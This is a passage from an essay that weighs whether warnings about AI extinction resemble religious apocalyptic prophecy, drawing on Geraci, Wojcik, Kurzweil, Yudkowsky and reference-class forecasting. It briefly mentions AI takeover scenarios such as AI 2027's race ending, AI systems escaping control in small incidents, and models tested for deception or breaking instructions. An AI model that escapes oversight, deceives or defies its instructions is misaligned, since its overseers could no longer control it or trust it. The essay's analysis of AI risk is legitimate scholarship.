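Wessinger also distinguishes catastrophic from progressive millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists think humanity is in constant decline and a superhuman agent will destroy the world as we know it before creating a new one for the chosen. Progressive millennialists think humanity is improving and people who follow a divine or superhuman plan can build the new world themselves. Wessinger arrived at the progressive category while studying Annie Besant, a British socialist turned Theosophist who campaigned for Indian self-government and expected a "World Teacher" whose message would make a new civilisation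 possible. Progressive millennialism can be sudden and violent. Wessinger's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved, and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia.

Both types promise salvation, but some people mainly expect a disaster and want to stop it. In *Avertive Apocalypticism*, the folklorist Wojcik (2011) uses the title term for the belief that people can prevent a coming catastrophe if they act correctly in time. He contrasts this with the more common fatalism. Many American evangelicals, for instance, believe that God has fixed the course of the last days, so they regard trying to prevent the destruction by promoting peace in the Middle East as hopeless and sometimes as heresy.

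One of Wojcik's avertive cases is Veronica Lueken of Queens, New York, who relayed messages from the Virgin Mary for more than twenty years until her death in 1995. The messages warned that a comet, a third world war and other disasters would kill three quarters of humanity unless people prayed, did penance and returned to traditional Catholicism. Another is the Aetherius Society, founded by a man who said he was in contact with beings from space. Its members claim that their prayers ended the Cold War and prevented an earthquake that would have sunk California.

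Wojcik extends the term to secular warnings, such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which argued that a large nuclear war would end civilisation and that disarmament could prevent it. This makes the category very wide, since a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die young also predicts a disaster that the right behaviour can avert. Lueken and Schell differ in how the remedy is supposed to work. Prayer stops Lueken's comet because God relents, whereas disarmament prevents nuclear war by removing the weapons, a mechanism anyone can understand without sharing a faith.

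### Geraci's case

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed comparison between AI and apocalyptic religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, an article whose title became the usual name for the idea, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robotics and AI.

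The ancient apocalyptic texts date from the second century BCE to the first century CE, when Greek and then Roman rulers controlled Israel. Geraci (2024), in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, describes their world as divided between good and evil, with evil apparently winning. He distinguishes these texts from older prophecy such as Isaiah, where he reads God's promise of new heavens and a new earth as a metaphor. In 1 Enoch and Revelation, he argues, the old heaven really passes away.

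The modern texts are mainly two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Much of the comparison concerns uploading a person's mind into a computer. The table lists the parallels, with some of the passages Geraci (2010) cites for them in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*.

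| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation in a divided world | The faithful suffer while evil rules | The mind is valuable, but the body limits what it can learn and then dies | *Mind Children*, p. 121 |
| Imminent transformation | God will soon defeat evil | Exponential progress leads to a singularity | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, pp. 13–30 and 126 |
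| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds live in robots, and later in virtual bodies | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, p. 142 |
| Return of the dead | God raises the dead | Powerful computers recreate dead people as simulations | *Mind Children*, pp. 122–124 |
| New world | A new heaven and a new earth replace the old | Intelligence spreads through the universe and turns its matter into thinking machinery | *Robot*, p. 163; *The Singularity Is Near*, p. 21 |

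The parallels at the bottom of the table are the most impressive because they are so specific. Many people expect computers to improve, but few expect the dead to return and the stars to think. The parallel about a divided world is looser. In Revelation, good and evil are armies with commanders, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil object to slow learning, poor memory and death. Their accounts include no Satan and no damnation for people who refuse to upload. Geraci also acknowledges that some of the writers he studies depart from the pattern. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

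Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. A list of similarities can't establish this. Almost everyone dislikes the prospect of death, and a person who already thinks of the mind as software could think of backing it up without any influence from the Bible. To support the claim, a historian would have to trace how the ideas passed from religious writers to engineers.

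The historian David Noble attempted this in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that from the Middle Ages on, many Europeans came to see the practical arts as a way of recovering the perfection Adam had lost. An important figure in his account is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and thought the last was near. Noble traced the hope of redemption through technology from medieval monasteries to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. His history makes Geraci's causal claim more plausible, since it shows that religious and technical ambitions were associated for centuries. It leaves open whether Moravec would have written anything different in a culture without the Book of Revelation.

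Ali (2019), a lecturer in computing, makes a different criticism of Geraci, that he neglects race and colonialism in the history of Western apocalyptic thought. On this view, it matters who counts as "humanity" in stories about humanity's salvation or extinction. Thelot (2026) raises a similar question about money in *The AI Apocalypse*, and suspects that only people with access to the right technology would enter the digital heaven. Kurzweil's future would then have something like the chosen few of the older texts, though he does not intend to exclude anyone.

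The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people with such expectations. Her example of existential hope is a transhumanist conference she observed at a British university, where speakers hoped to use technology to abolish suffering and eventually death. For existential despair, she looked at discussions on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, where some participants feared that AI would dominate humanity or do worse. She regards both as forms of anxiety, because even the hopeful group believed that life as it is now is unacceptable. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) describes AI as a "millenarian project" with utopian and dystopian versions, partly because human-level AI always seems to lie in the future.

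This account explains well why the same people often move between hope and fear. It is less useful for judging forecasts, since a person can be anxious about a real danger, an imaginary one, or one whose size nobody knows.

### Forecasts that fit and forecasts that don't

Kurzweil closely fits the definition of progressive millennialism. He predicts a collective transformation by 2045, with an end to ageing and death, and he expects human beings to bring it about by continuing what they already do. His "law of accelerating returns" partly takes the place of a divine plan, because it is supposed to make the outcome inevitable. His prediction includes no catastrophe or judgement. He also refuses to call the coming epoch utopian, which is strange for someone predicting a paradise, though his descriptions of it are mostly cheerful.

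Kurzweil's dates also resemble a religious pattern. Wessinger quotes the scholar Jacqueline Stone on "managed millennialism", in which salvation is close enough for believers' efforts to matter but not so close that it disrupts daily life. In 2005, a singularity forty years away was near enough that many of Kurzweil's readers could hope to live to see it, and far enough away that they could keep working at their jobs.

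Yudkowsky and Soares fit much less well. The extinction they warn of would include the people who predicted it, and no better world would follow. Geraci considers this difference decisive. He calls Hollywood disaster films "eschatological" rather than apocalyptic because they show the end of the world without the beginning of a new one. The ancient apocalypses were good news for their intended readers, who expected to be on the winning side, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a disaster with no winning side. Yudkowsky and Soares are also not fatalists, since they think people can prevent the disaster by not building the machine. "Avertive apocalypticism" describes them in Wojcik's widest sense, which also covers Schell.

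One reply is that Yudkowsky does have a paradise in mind. His ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality, as Farrell (2026) points out in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*. A superintelligence with the right goals might deliver that paradise. Thelot goes further and fits AI doom into a six-stage pattern: a corrupt world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. The researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer, and Thelot describes the cataclysm as both inevitable and necessary for paradise.

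Thelot assembles this story from people who disagree with one another. The imperfect body and the digital utopia come mostly from optimists such as Kurzweil, and the mortal danger comes from Yudkowsky. More importantly, Yudkowsky treats the catastrophe and the paradise as alternative outcomes. In Revelation, God destroys the old world to make room for the new one, so a believer can look forward to the destruction. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can't look forward to extinction, because it would permanently rule out the good future.

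*AI 2027* falls between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. It has the urgency of a prophecy, with a year in its title and an upheaval that transforms the world within a few years. But it has two endings. If the companies keep racing, the AI kills nearly everyone. If they slow down and rebuild their systems more safely, people gain great wealth and cures for many diseases, though a small group holds a dangerous amount of power. A new world is therefore possible but not guaranteed, which is the opposite of the fixed plan that Wojcik finds at the centre of most apocalyptic thought.

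Warnings about the same danger can be of different types. Schell and some evangelicals both feared nuclear weapons, which certainly exist. Schell described a nuclear war that people could start or prevent, and that would leave nothing worth having. The evangelicals have expected much the same war as a step in God's plan, followed by the return of Christ.

Climate change has also attracted both kinds of thinking. Wojcik mentions radical environmentalists who believe that society must collapse for the world to be renewed, a belief close to catastrophic millennialism. By contrast, in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave best estimates of warming by the end of the century that ranged from about 1.4°C to 4.4°C above nineteenth-century levels, depending on future emissions. Such a projection has no single day on which the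 world ends and no paradise afterwards, and each fraction of a degree makes some difference. An activist can turn it into an apocalypse by saying that humanity has twelve years left, but the projection contains no such deadline.

| Forecast | Soon? | Does the present order end? | Is it inevitable? | Is there a new world? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Yes | Yes, by divine violence | Yes | Yes, after the destruction | Catastrophic millennialism |
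| Kurzweil | By 2045 | Yes, without a catastrophe | Nearly | Yes | Progressive millennialism |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No date, but urgent | Yes, by extinction | Only if someone builds superintelligence | No | Secular avertive warning |
| *AI 2027* | Within a few years | Yes | No, it has two endings | In one ending | Secular avertive warning, with a hopeful alternative |
| Schell on nuclear war | No date | Yes | No | No | Secular avertive warning |
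| Climate projections | Already under way | It changes by degrees | Partly, depending on emissions | No | None |

AI utopia thus fits the religious pattern better than AI doom does. The comparison is usually applied to people alarmed about AI, perhaps because "apocalypse" now means catastrophe in everyday speech. In the word's older sense, the optimist's account is the most apocalyptic in the table after Revelation.

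### Religious words, religious structure and religious belief

A writer can use religious words without meaning anything religious. Shalizi and Farrell, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, quote the quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson, who compared people who accept "the coming machine god" only after it has solved a famous mathematical problem to people who accept Jesus only after he has returned on a cloud. His point is ordinary forecasting advice, that evidence should change people's minds before it becomes overwhelming. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto in favour of technology begins sentence after sentence with "We believe". The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) compares this to a creed, but also to the American yard signs announcing that a household believes "science is real", so the form can be political as well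 as religious.

Vocabulary is therefore the weakest evidence of the three, in either direction. The New York Times used an Old Testament phrase about a real weapon in 1945, when it wrote that the atomic bomb had "sowed the whirlwind", according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint.

A forecast can also have a religious structure even if the forecaster rejects the religion. Geraci notes that almost all the writers he studies reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, yet they promise immortality, resurrection and a perfected universe. A critic has to show this kind of likeness feature by feature, and can get it wrong, as Thelot does with the place of catastrophe in Yudkowsky's argument. The likeness is easier to show in Kurzweil's case than in most because, as Geraci reports, Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

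Religious belief is different again, because it requires someone to hold that God or some other sacred power is involved. The Mint column describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150. He told them that "AI wants to be God" and said its surveillance powers would serve the events foretold in Revelation. He expects the rapture, in which God takes the faithful up from the earth, and worries about those left behind for the tribulations. He says he has never seen his congregation so anxious about anything in about fifty years of preaching. Yet his belief in the apocalypse has not made him oppose AI. He hopes it will cure diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead.

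The investor Peter Thiel, who describes himself as a Christian, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025 on the Antichrist, a deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before Christ returns. According to press reports of leaked recordings, Thiel suggested that in this century the Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as people of that type. He worried that such a figure would use fear of catastrophe to set up a world government. It is hard to tell from outside how literally he means this, but if he does mean it, he is accusing Yudkowsky, a secular pessimist, of helping to bring about the end times by trying to prevent a catastrophe.

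In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a teaching letter to the whole Church, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Mint reports that he compared the present situation with the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story in which people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God confuses their languages and scatters them. The pope wrote that the risk of dehumanisation is an old temptation that "today takes on a technical guise". The comparison is religious, but it has none of the structure of an apocalypse. Babel comes near the beginning of the Bible, its builders survive, and history continues. The pope used it to warn about pride and about treating people as means, which can happen at any time and at any level of machine intelligence.

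Other churches have taken up the subject in similarly practical terms. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit in August 2026, and the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in October. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he was "very uncomfortable" with attempts to give AI models religious force, and called it a safety issue. Religious words, structure and belief do not all occur together in any of these cases, so anyone who says that fear of AI "is religious" should say which of the three they mean.

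### American and Chinese fears

If the framing comes from Christianity, we would expect people in countries with other traditions to fear different things, and the Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan thinks they do. He discussed the subject with the journalist Annalee Newitz for New Scientist in October 2026, in a piece summarised by the Russian news site 72news.ru. Newitz argues that the idea of superintelligence repeats a Christian picture in which an all-powerful God rules through a class of priests. On this view, arguments between AI pessimists and enthusiasts resemble quarrels between sects about what God intends.

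Chen replied that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God. Its deities are more like powerful neighbours with jobs to do, so people more readily imagine AI as a tool, an official, an assistant or a member of the family. He said that Americans ask a theological question about AI, who will save or condemn them, while the deepest Chinese fear is a historical one, of arriving late for another industrial revolution. Chen has written for both audiences. In *Tomorrow is today*, he recalls that *AI 2041*, which he wrote with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, appeared in English in 2021 and in Chinese a year later.

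The fear of lateness has an obvious source in Chinese history. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes how Mao promised in 1957 to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States, then led the country into campaigns that killed tens of millions of people. The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, complicates Chen's contrast because it is one of Wessinger's examples of revolutionary millennialism. Chen's historical question may be less secular than it sounds, since a nation can ask whether it will catch up in time and still expect a sudden, total transformation that justifies any sacrifice.

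Religions other than Christianity also have visions of the end. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021) describes early Islamic traditions about a day of judgement, an Antichrist and the return of Jesus, and Hindu cycles in which the world is destroyed and remade. Buddhism has its own cycles of decay, and in both the Hindu and Buddhist cycles no ending is final.

Geraci's main comparison is with Japan. He reports that factories there sometimes held Shinto ceremonies when they installed their first industrial robots, and workers brought the machines flowers. In Shinto, sacred power can dwell in rocks, trees and manufactured things, so a robot with a spirit is not a rival to God. The roboticist Masahiro Mori said that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, but he also said that no one can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. These examples show that a religious tradition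 can lead people to welcome machines as well as fear them, but religion may not be the main reason for the difference, because Japan also had an expanding industry that needed workers.

The same caution applies to China. Big Think describes Buddhists as early users of printing and, more recently, of smartphone rituals and robot monks, and mentions studies in which Chinese respondents show little fear of AI. People sometimes cite Buddhism to explain those results, but decades of rising incomes could explain them too, since people who have seen new technology arrive with prosperity have good reason to expect more of both. A better test would compare people with similar incomes and knowledge of AI but different religious backgrounds. If Chen is right, people raised to believe in an almighty God should be more inclined to imagine AI as a saviour or a judge, even when they think it equally likely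 to go wrong.

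## Whether resemblance to religion counts against a claim

People who show that a warning about AI looks like a prophecy usually want to conclude that the warning is false, or at least that nobody needs to act on it. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Predictions that AI will destroy humanity resemble religious predictions of the end of the world.
2. Every religious prediction of the end of the world that has come due has failed.
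3. A prediction that resembles a long series of failures will probably fail too.
4. The predictions about AI will therefore probably fail.

Thelot argues almost exactly this way, citing a list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world. Thelot concludes that the similarities make the AI warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as an expression of old anxieties.

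### The case for the argument

The best-known version of the comparison to religion is a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb and published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). Bjarnason (2023), in *Superintelligence*, quotes what the talk says about the fear of superintelligent machines: "What it really is is a form of religion." According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), Cegłowski also called it "Religion 2.0" because it promises immortality and a God that people build themselves.

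He also made arguments that did not depend on the resemblance to religion. Like Kevin Kelly, he denied that intelligence lies on a single scale, and he pointed out that even Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. But he granted that "enough people take this scenario seriously that we have to take them seriously", which Roblog's *Superintelligence* (2021) quotes.

Cegłowski thought it reasonable to judge an argument partly by the people who make it. If strangers in robes offer a clever proof that a spaceship is coming for them, a sensible person doesn't join them just because the proof has no obvious mistake. Clever people can argue themselves into almost anything, and nobody has time to refute every argument. Cegłowski was also suspicious of how well belief in the singularity suits programmers. Boing Boing (2016) quotes him as saying that anyone committed to this belief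 must rank AI research above malaria, war and starving children, because trillions of future lives depend on the research.

Some critics strengthen the argument by explaining why it doesn't apply to climate science, which also predicts disasters. Climate scientists have a better forecasting record than AI researchers. When researchers checked 17 climate model projections made from 1970 onwards, all had predicted warming and ten had got its rate about right. AI researchers spent decades promising too much. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, spent about $850 million on intelligent computers and ended quietly in 1992.

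The comparison is fair for the twentieth century, but more recent forecasts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. It also mixes different kinds of prediction. Climate scientists were right about intermediate steps, such as the amount of warming, and AI researchers have been right about some as well, but neither group has a track record of predicting the end of civilisation. A theory can also deserve belief before it has a track record, as the greenhouse effect did in the nineteenth century, long before anyone had measured the warming.

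### Why the old predictions failed

A long series of failed predictions counts against a new one only if the new one shares whatever made the others fail. William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, expected Christ to return by 21 March 1844. He had read the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years and counted them from 457 BCE. When the day passed, he moved the date to 18 April, and one of his followers then calculated 22 October. Miller's method had no connection with anything that could cause the world to end, so no observation could have corrected his prediction before the date arrived.

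A forecast that extends METR's time horizons may be just as wrong, but a year of slow progress would reveal the error early. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is harder to defend this way because it is a personal judgment. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) agrees with a critic who complained that the figure seemed to come from nowhere.

### Bad origins and stuck thermometers

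A belief can have a strange origin and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have that shape. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Even if Geraci is right that AI enthusiasts inherited their hopes from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, that alone does not show that the hopes are vain.

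A debunking argument claims instead that people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. A thermometer stuck at 20°C may be right, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature. If Western culture led people to announce the end of the world whenever a powerful technology appeared, their announcements would likewise be no evidence that the technology would end it.

Suppose a reader gives the danger from AI a 5% chance before hearing from any expert. If experts would raise the alarm with 90% probability when the danger is real and 30% when it isn't, hearing the alarm should raise the reader's estimate to about 14%. If they would raise it with 90% probability in both cases, the estimate should stay at 5%. A successful debunking therefore removes the experts' testimony as evidence, but it doesn't reduce the estimate to zero or affect any measurements and arguments that readers can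 check for themselves.

To debunk the alarm about AI, a critic would need evidence that the alarm doesn't respond to the facts. The best evidence would come from comparing researchers who are equally knowledgeable about AI but grew up with different religions. Individual cases help only a little. Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Hinton about extreme risks from AI, which counts slightly against the alarm having a purely Christian origin. But Yao spent decades at American universities, where he may have absorbed Christian ideas.

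A critic could also check whether the timing of people's alarm follows the evidence. Hinton long thought that machines smarter than people were decades away, and publicly changed his mind in 2023 after seeing what language models could do. The AI Futures Project has moved its predicted dates both earlier and later as new measurements came in. These changes suggest that the views respond to evidence, though people can respond to evidence and still overreact to it.

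Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, claims the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. But such companies may attract believers, so it would help to know how many employees were already alarmed when they applied.

Ball thinks the real counter-argument to Coxon and Hubinger is about how the industry frames its claims, not the probabilities. He says AI companies exploit a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. That history may explain why Coxon's posts frightened so many readers, but it doesn't rebut Coxon's reasons unless Coxon got those from the stories too.

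Reassurance, like alarm, can persist regardless of the evidence. Many religious people have believed that God would not let humanity disappear, and a person can keep the feeling of safety after losing the faith. Anyone who traces alarm to the Book of Revelation should also ask where confidence in human survival comes from.

### What 200 failures imply

The record of failed predictions does carry some weight, and an old formula gives a rough idea of how much. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely an event is after a series of trials if nobody knew anything about its chance beforehand. Let p be the unknown chance that a prediction of the end comes true, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so each failure makes small values of p more credible. Averaging p, with each value weighted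 by how well it explains the failures, gives

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 200 failures the next prediction has a chance of 1/202, or about 0.5%.

That is low, but it is four times the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. So even someone who accepts the argument from past failures has a reason to spend money on preventing the disaster.

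The figure also depends on whether one counts failed dates or the separate ideas behind them. Miller's movement produced at least three dates from one idea. Harold Camping, an American radio host, suggested that the rapture might come in September 1994, then announced it for 21 May 2011, with the end of the world to follow on 21 October. If the 200 failures come from only 40 separate ideas, the rule gives 1/42, or about 2.4%.

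Applying Laplace's rule to an easy case shows another problem with it. *What is the rapture* (Almond, 2025) describes evangelical Christians on TikTok who expected the rapture in a particular week of September 2025. The rule would have given their prediction a 0.5% chance too, but few people outside the movement would have bet on it even at odds of 10,000 to 1, because they saw nothing in how the prediction was made that would make it reliable. If people go below 0.5% for the rapture on those grounds, they also have to consider how predictions about AI are made, which may lead to a higher or lower probability.

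### The choice of reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the base rate for a new case. Forecasters call this method the outside view, and it can work very well. In a 1994 experiment, psychology students predicted that they would finish their theses in about 34 days on average, but they took about 55. They would have predicted more accurately if they had ignored their plans and asked how long other students had needed.

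AI has no such obvious reference class. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson chose the class of great jumps in economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years under farming, and now doubles about every 15 years. A third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's outside view thus implies an enormous upheaval, though he thought it unlikely that a single AI would overpower everyone else.

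Yudkowsky replied that the method works when the new case has the same causes as the old ones, as one student's thesis does with another's. He thought that minds able to redesign themselves would be a new cause, so the old growth rates were a poor guide. Two years later taw, a contributor to LessWrong, put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and said that none of them had come true. Yudkowsky objected that this ends the discussion, because each person can pick a favourite class and then refuse to talk about the details of the case.

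He had a point, but details can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story feel more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to be true. It is better to compare several classes and ask what each leaves out.

| Reference class | Record | What it suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prophecies of the end | More than 200, all wrong | Extinction very unlikely | Most came from scripture |
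| Scientific warnings of great harm | Mixed: right about the ozone layer, wrong about mass famine in the 1970s | Some serious harm quite possible | Few predicted extinction |
| New technologies | Some have killed millions, none has killed everyone | Accidents likely, extinction unlikely | Earlier technologies could not plan |
| A more capable group meeting a weaker one | The weaker group often lost its land and power, and sometimes most of its people | Loss of control a serious possibility | The weaker group did not build the stronger one |
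| Jumps in economic growth | Two | Extremely fast change | Only two cases |

The most alarming comparison is with meetings between unequal groups. Within about fifty years of British settlement in 1803, violence and disease had killed all but a small number of the several thousand Aboriginal people of Tasmania, though their descendants live there today. But people can train and test AI, or decide not to create it, and the Tasmanians had no such control over the settlers.

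Scientific warnings are hard to judge afterwards because a good one may prevent the disaster it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments later banned most uses of the gases, and the worst damage never happened. Someone who counts only disasters that happened would call this warning a false alarm.

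The classes support different conclusions, and averaging them would mean little because the list could easily be longer. Together they make near-certainty in either direction hard to defend.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in a 2021 post called "Taboo 'Outside View'", complained that people now use the phrase for many different things, including reference classes, trend lines, deference to experts, and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. Evidence that one of these methods works is not evidence that the others do, so he suggested naming the method instead of using the phrase. On this view, "this sounds like a cult" and "200 such predictions have failed" are separate arguments, and the research on students and their theses does not support the first.

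### The predictions nobody could have recorded

If a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it, so anyone reviewing past predictions of extinction will find only failures, however reliable the forecasters were. An unbroken record of failures is therefore weaker evidence against predictions of extinction than it would be against predictions of earthquakes.

Philosophers disagree about how strongly humanity's survival counts as evidence that past dangers were small. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still conclude from his survival that the marksmen probably meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that past dangers were small. But it is weak evidence against small risks. If each of 200 predicted ends of the world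 had carried a one-in-a-thousand risk, humanity would still have had an 82% chance of surviving them all.

The selection effect also matters mainly for warnings like Yudkowsky's, in which nobody survives to see the prediction come true. Most religious predictions failed in front of people who would have noticed a success, so the selection effect doesn't excuse those failures. For example, Camping's supporters expected about 3% of the world's population to vanish in the rapture of May 2011, which the other 97% would have noticed.

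Disasters short of the end of the world leave survivors who record them, so historians can count them, study their causes and check whether anyone gave a useful warning. In 1348 the Black Death reached Siena, where the chronicler Agnolo di Tura buried five of his children. He wrote that so many died that everyone believed the end of the world had come. They were wrong, but the plague killed a third or more of Europe's people, and anyone who dismissed the panic as religious would have missed the danger.

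People survive near misses as well. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false. Such episodes reveal weaknesses in a system before it fails completely. The attack on Hugging Face was one such episode for AI. If AI systems tend to escape control, people should see many small escapes before a large one, and investigators can count them. But this evidence is limited, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, because the small escapes come from systems too weak to win.

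### Apocalypse and extinction

The argument from resemblance also assumes that the end of the world means the same thing in religion and in warnings about AI. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, denies this in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, writing that "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction heralds only the ending of sense." An apocalypse, he explains, completes the moral order of the universe, because justice is finally done and history turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction removes the only beings known to care about justice, and the universe continues without them.

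The difference weakens one possible objection, that people believe in the end because they hope for it, since extinction offers nobody a reward. Cegłowski's suspicion still applies, because a person may enjoy feeling important even in a story that ends badly.

Moynihan sees a resemblance between the fear of superintelligence and late medieval theology. Theologians such as William of Ockham worried about a God who could do anything to matter or minds and whom no rule could bind. They distinguished the orderly way God actually behaves from everything he could do, and Moynihan compares this to the difference between an aligned and an unaligned AI. But the two fears could have arisen independently, because anyone who thinks hard about an agent far stronger than himself will soon ask what limits it and whether he can trust it.

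He also recalls an earlier dispute of the same kind. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is illegitimate because it is Christian eschatology with God removed. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea had other sources, and that people came to see history as their own work partly because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. In Blumenberg's account, people then looked to the idea of progress to replace eschatology and explain things it could not, such as what history is for.

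Moynihan finds one religious leftover in the hope that an aligned AI will settle every question and bring history to a perfect final state. He admits that he overreached in a similar way at the end of his own book on extinction. But he insists that none of this makes the risks less real, and he asks people to be vigilant about how they frame them.

### The debate between Singler and Croft

In September 2026 the Religion Media Centre, a British organisation that briefs journalists on religion, held a discussion of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Bowring (2026), in *RMC Briefing*, introduces it by asking what it means to be human if machines can reason, create and make decisions. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) describes the two main speakers, Beth Singler and the former Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft.

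Singler compared the singularity to the rapture, with technology instead of God lifting people out of their bodies. She said that people who talk of AI doom go further and imagine a new society rising from the ruins. That is true of some enthusiasts, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares. She thought the important question was why people keep describing AI as either salvation or annihilation. She has also pointed out that prophecies of doom were often a way of criticising how people lived at the time.

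Croft, who had worked on AI in the House of Lords, replied that the dangers need attention whatever language people use for them. Peacock (2026), in *Religion news 25 September 2026*, summarises his message as a warning that politicians have failed to keep pace. Croft mentioned frequent changes of prime minister as one reason. He said that AI was already changing war, medicine and schools, and that nobody should dismiss it as science fiction.

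The two speakers disagreed less than the format suggests, because Singler was explaining how people talk and Croft was asking what governments should do. Neither offered much evidence about extinction. Croft's examples are serious, but an AI system can do harm in a school or on a battlefield without being able to kill everyone.

Their exchange shows that the argument from resemblance assumes "religious" means "false". A bishop does not accept that, and Singler doesn't use the comparison as an insult either. She says in Brickell's *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that people find it comforting to take up the big questions while ignoring how religions have addressed them. She sees the resemblance as a reason to read more theology.

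### How far the likeness should move a reader

Resemblance to religion should count most when a reader knows only that someone has announced the end of the world. A reasonable starting estimate of the probability that the danger is real is then 0.5% or less, which the reader should revise based on evidence about the proposed mechanism. Evidence that is twenty times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't should raise an estimate of 0.5% to about 9%. Evidence that is half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't should lower it to about 0.25%.

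Cegłowski opened his talk with an apocalyptic fear that scientists examined properly. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists wondered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, and a self-sustaining reaction would burn the air around the whole planet. He calls this a legitimate concern. The fear resembled a biblical apocalypse, but the physicists did not reject it for that reason. They calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. A 1946 Los Alamos report still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and there had been few experiments.

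Nobody can yet do an equally decisive calculation for AI. In 2016 Cegłowski complained that the subject is "completely inaccessible to experiment". That is less true now, because investigators can test models for deception and read the records of agents that broke their instructions. But estimates of the returns to research still range from values that would produce an intelligence explosion to values that would not, and no test shows how a much stronger system would behave. This uncertainty justifies more measurement and wide error bars, and pointing out that the warning sounds like the Book of Revelation does not reduce it.

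## Whether apocalyptic framing distorts risk assessment

A warning can be true and still mislead people if its wording makes them overrate one danger, overlook another or give up. Critics say apocalyptic talk about AI does all three. Evidence can support or undermine these claims whatever the real chance of extinction, because they are about how people think and how governments act.

### Present harms

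In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her argument assumes that attention is limited, so stories about the end of humanity displace stories about data centres and AI weapons.

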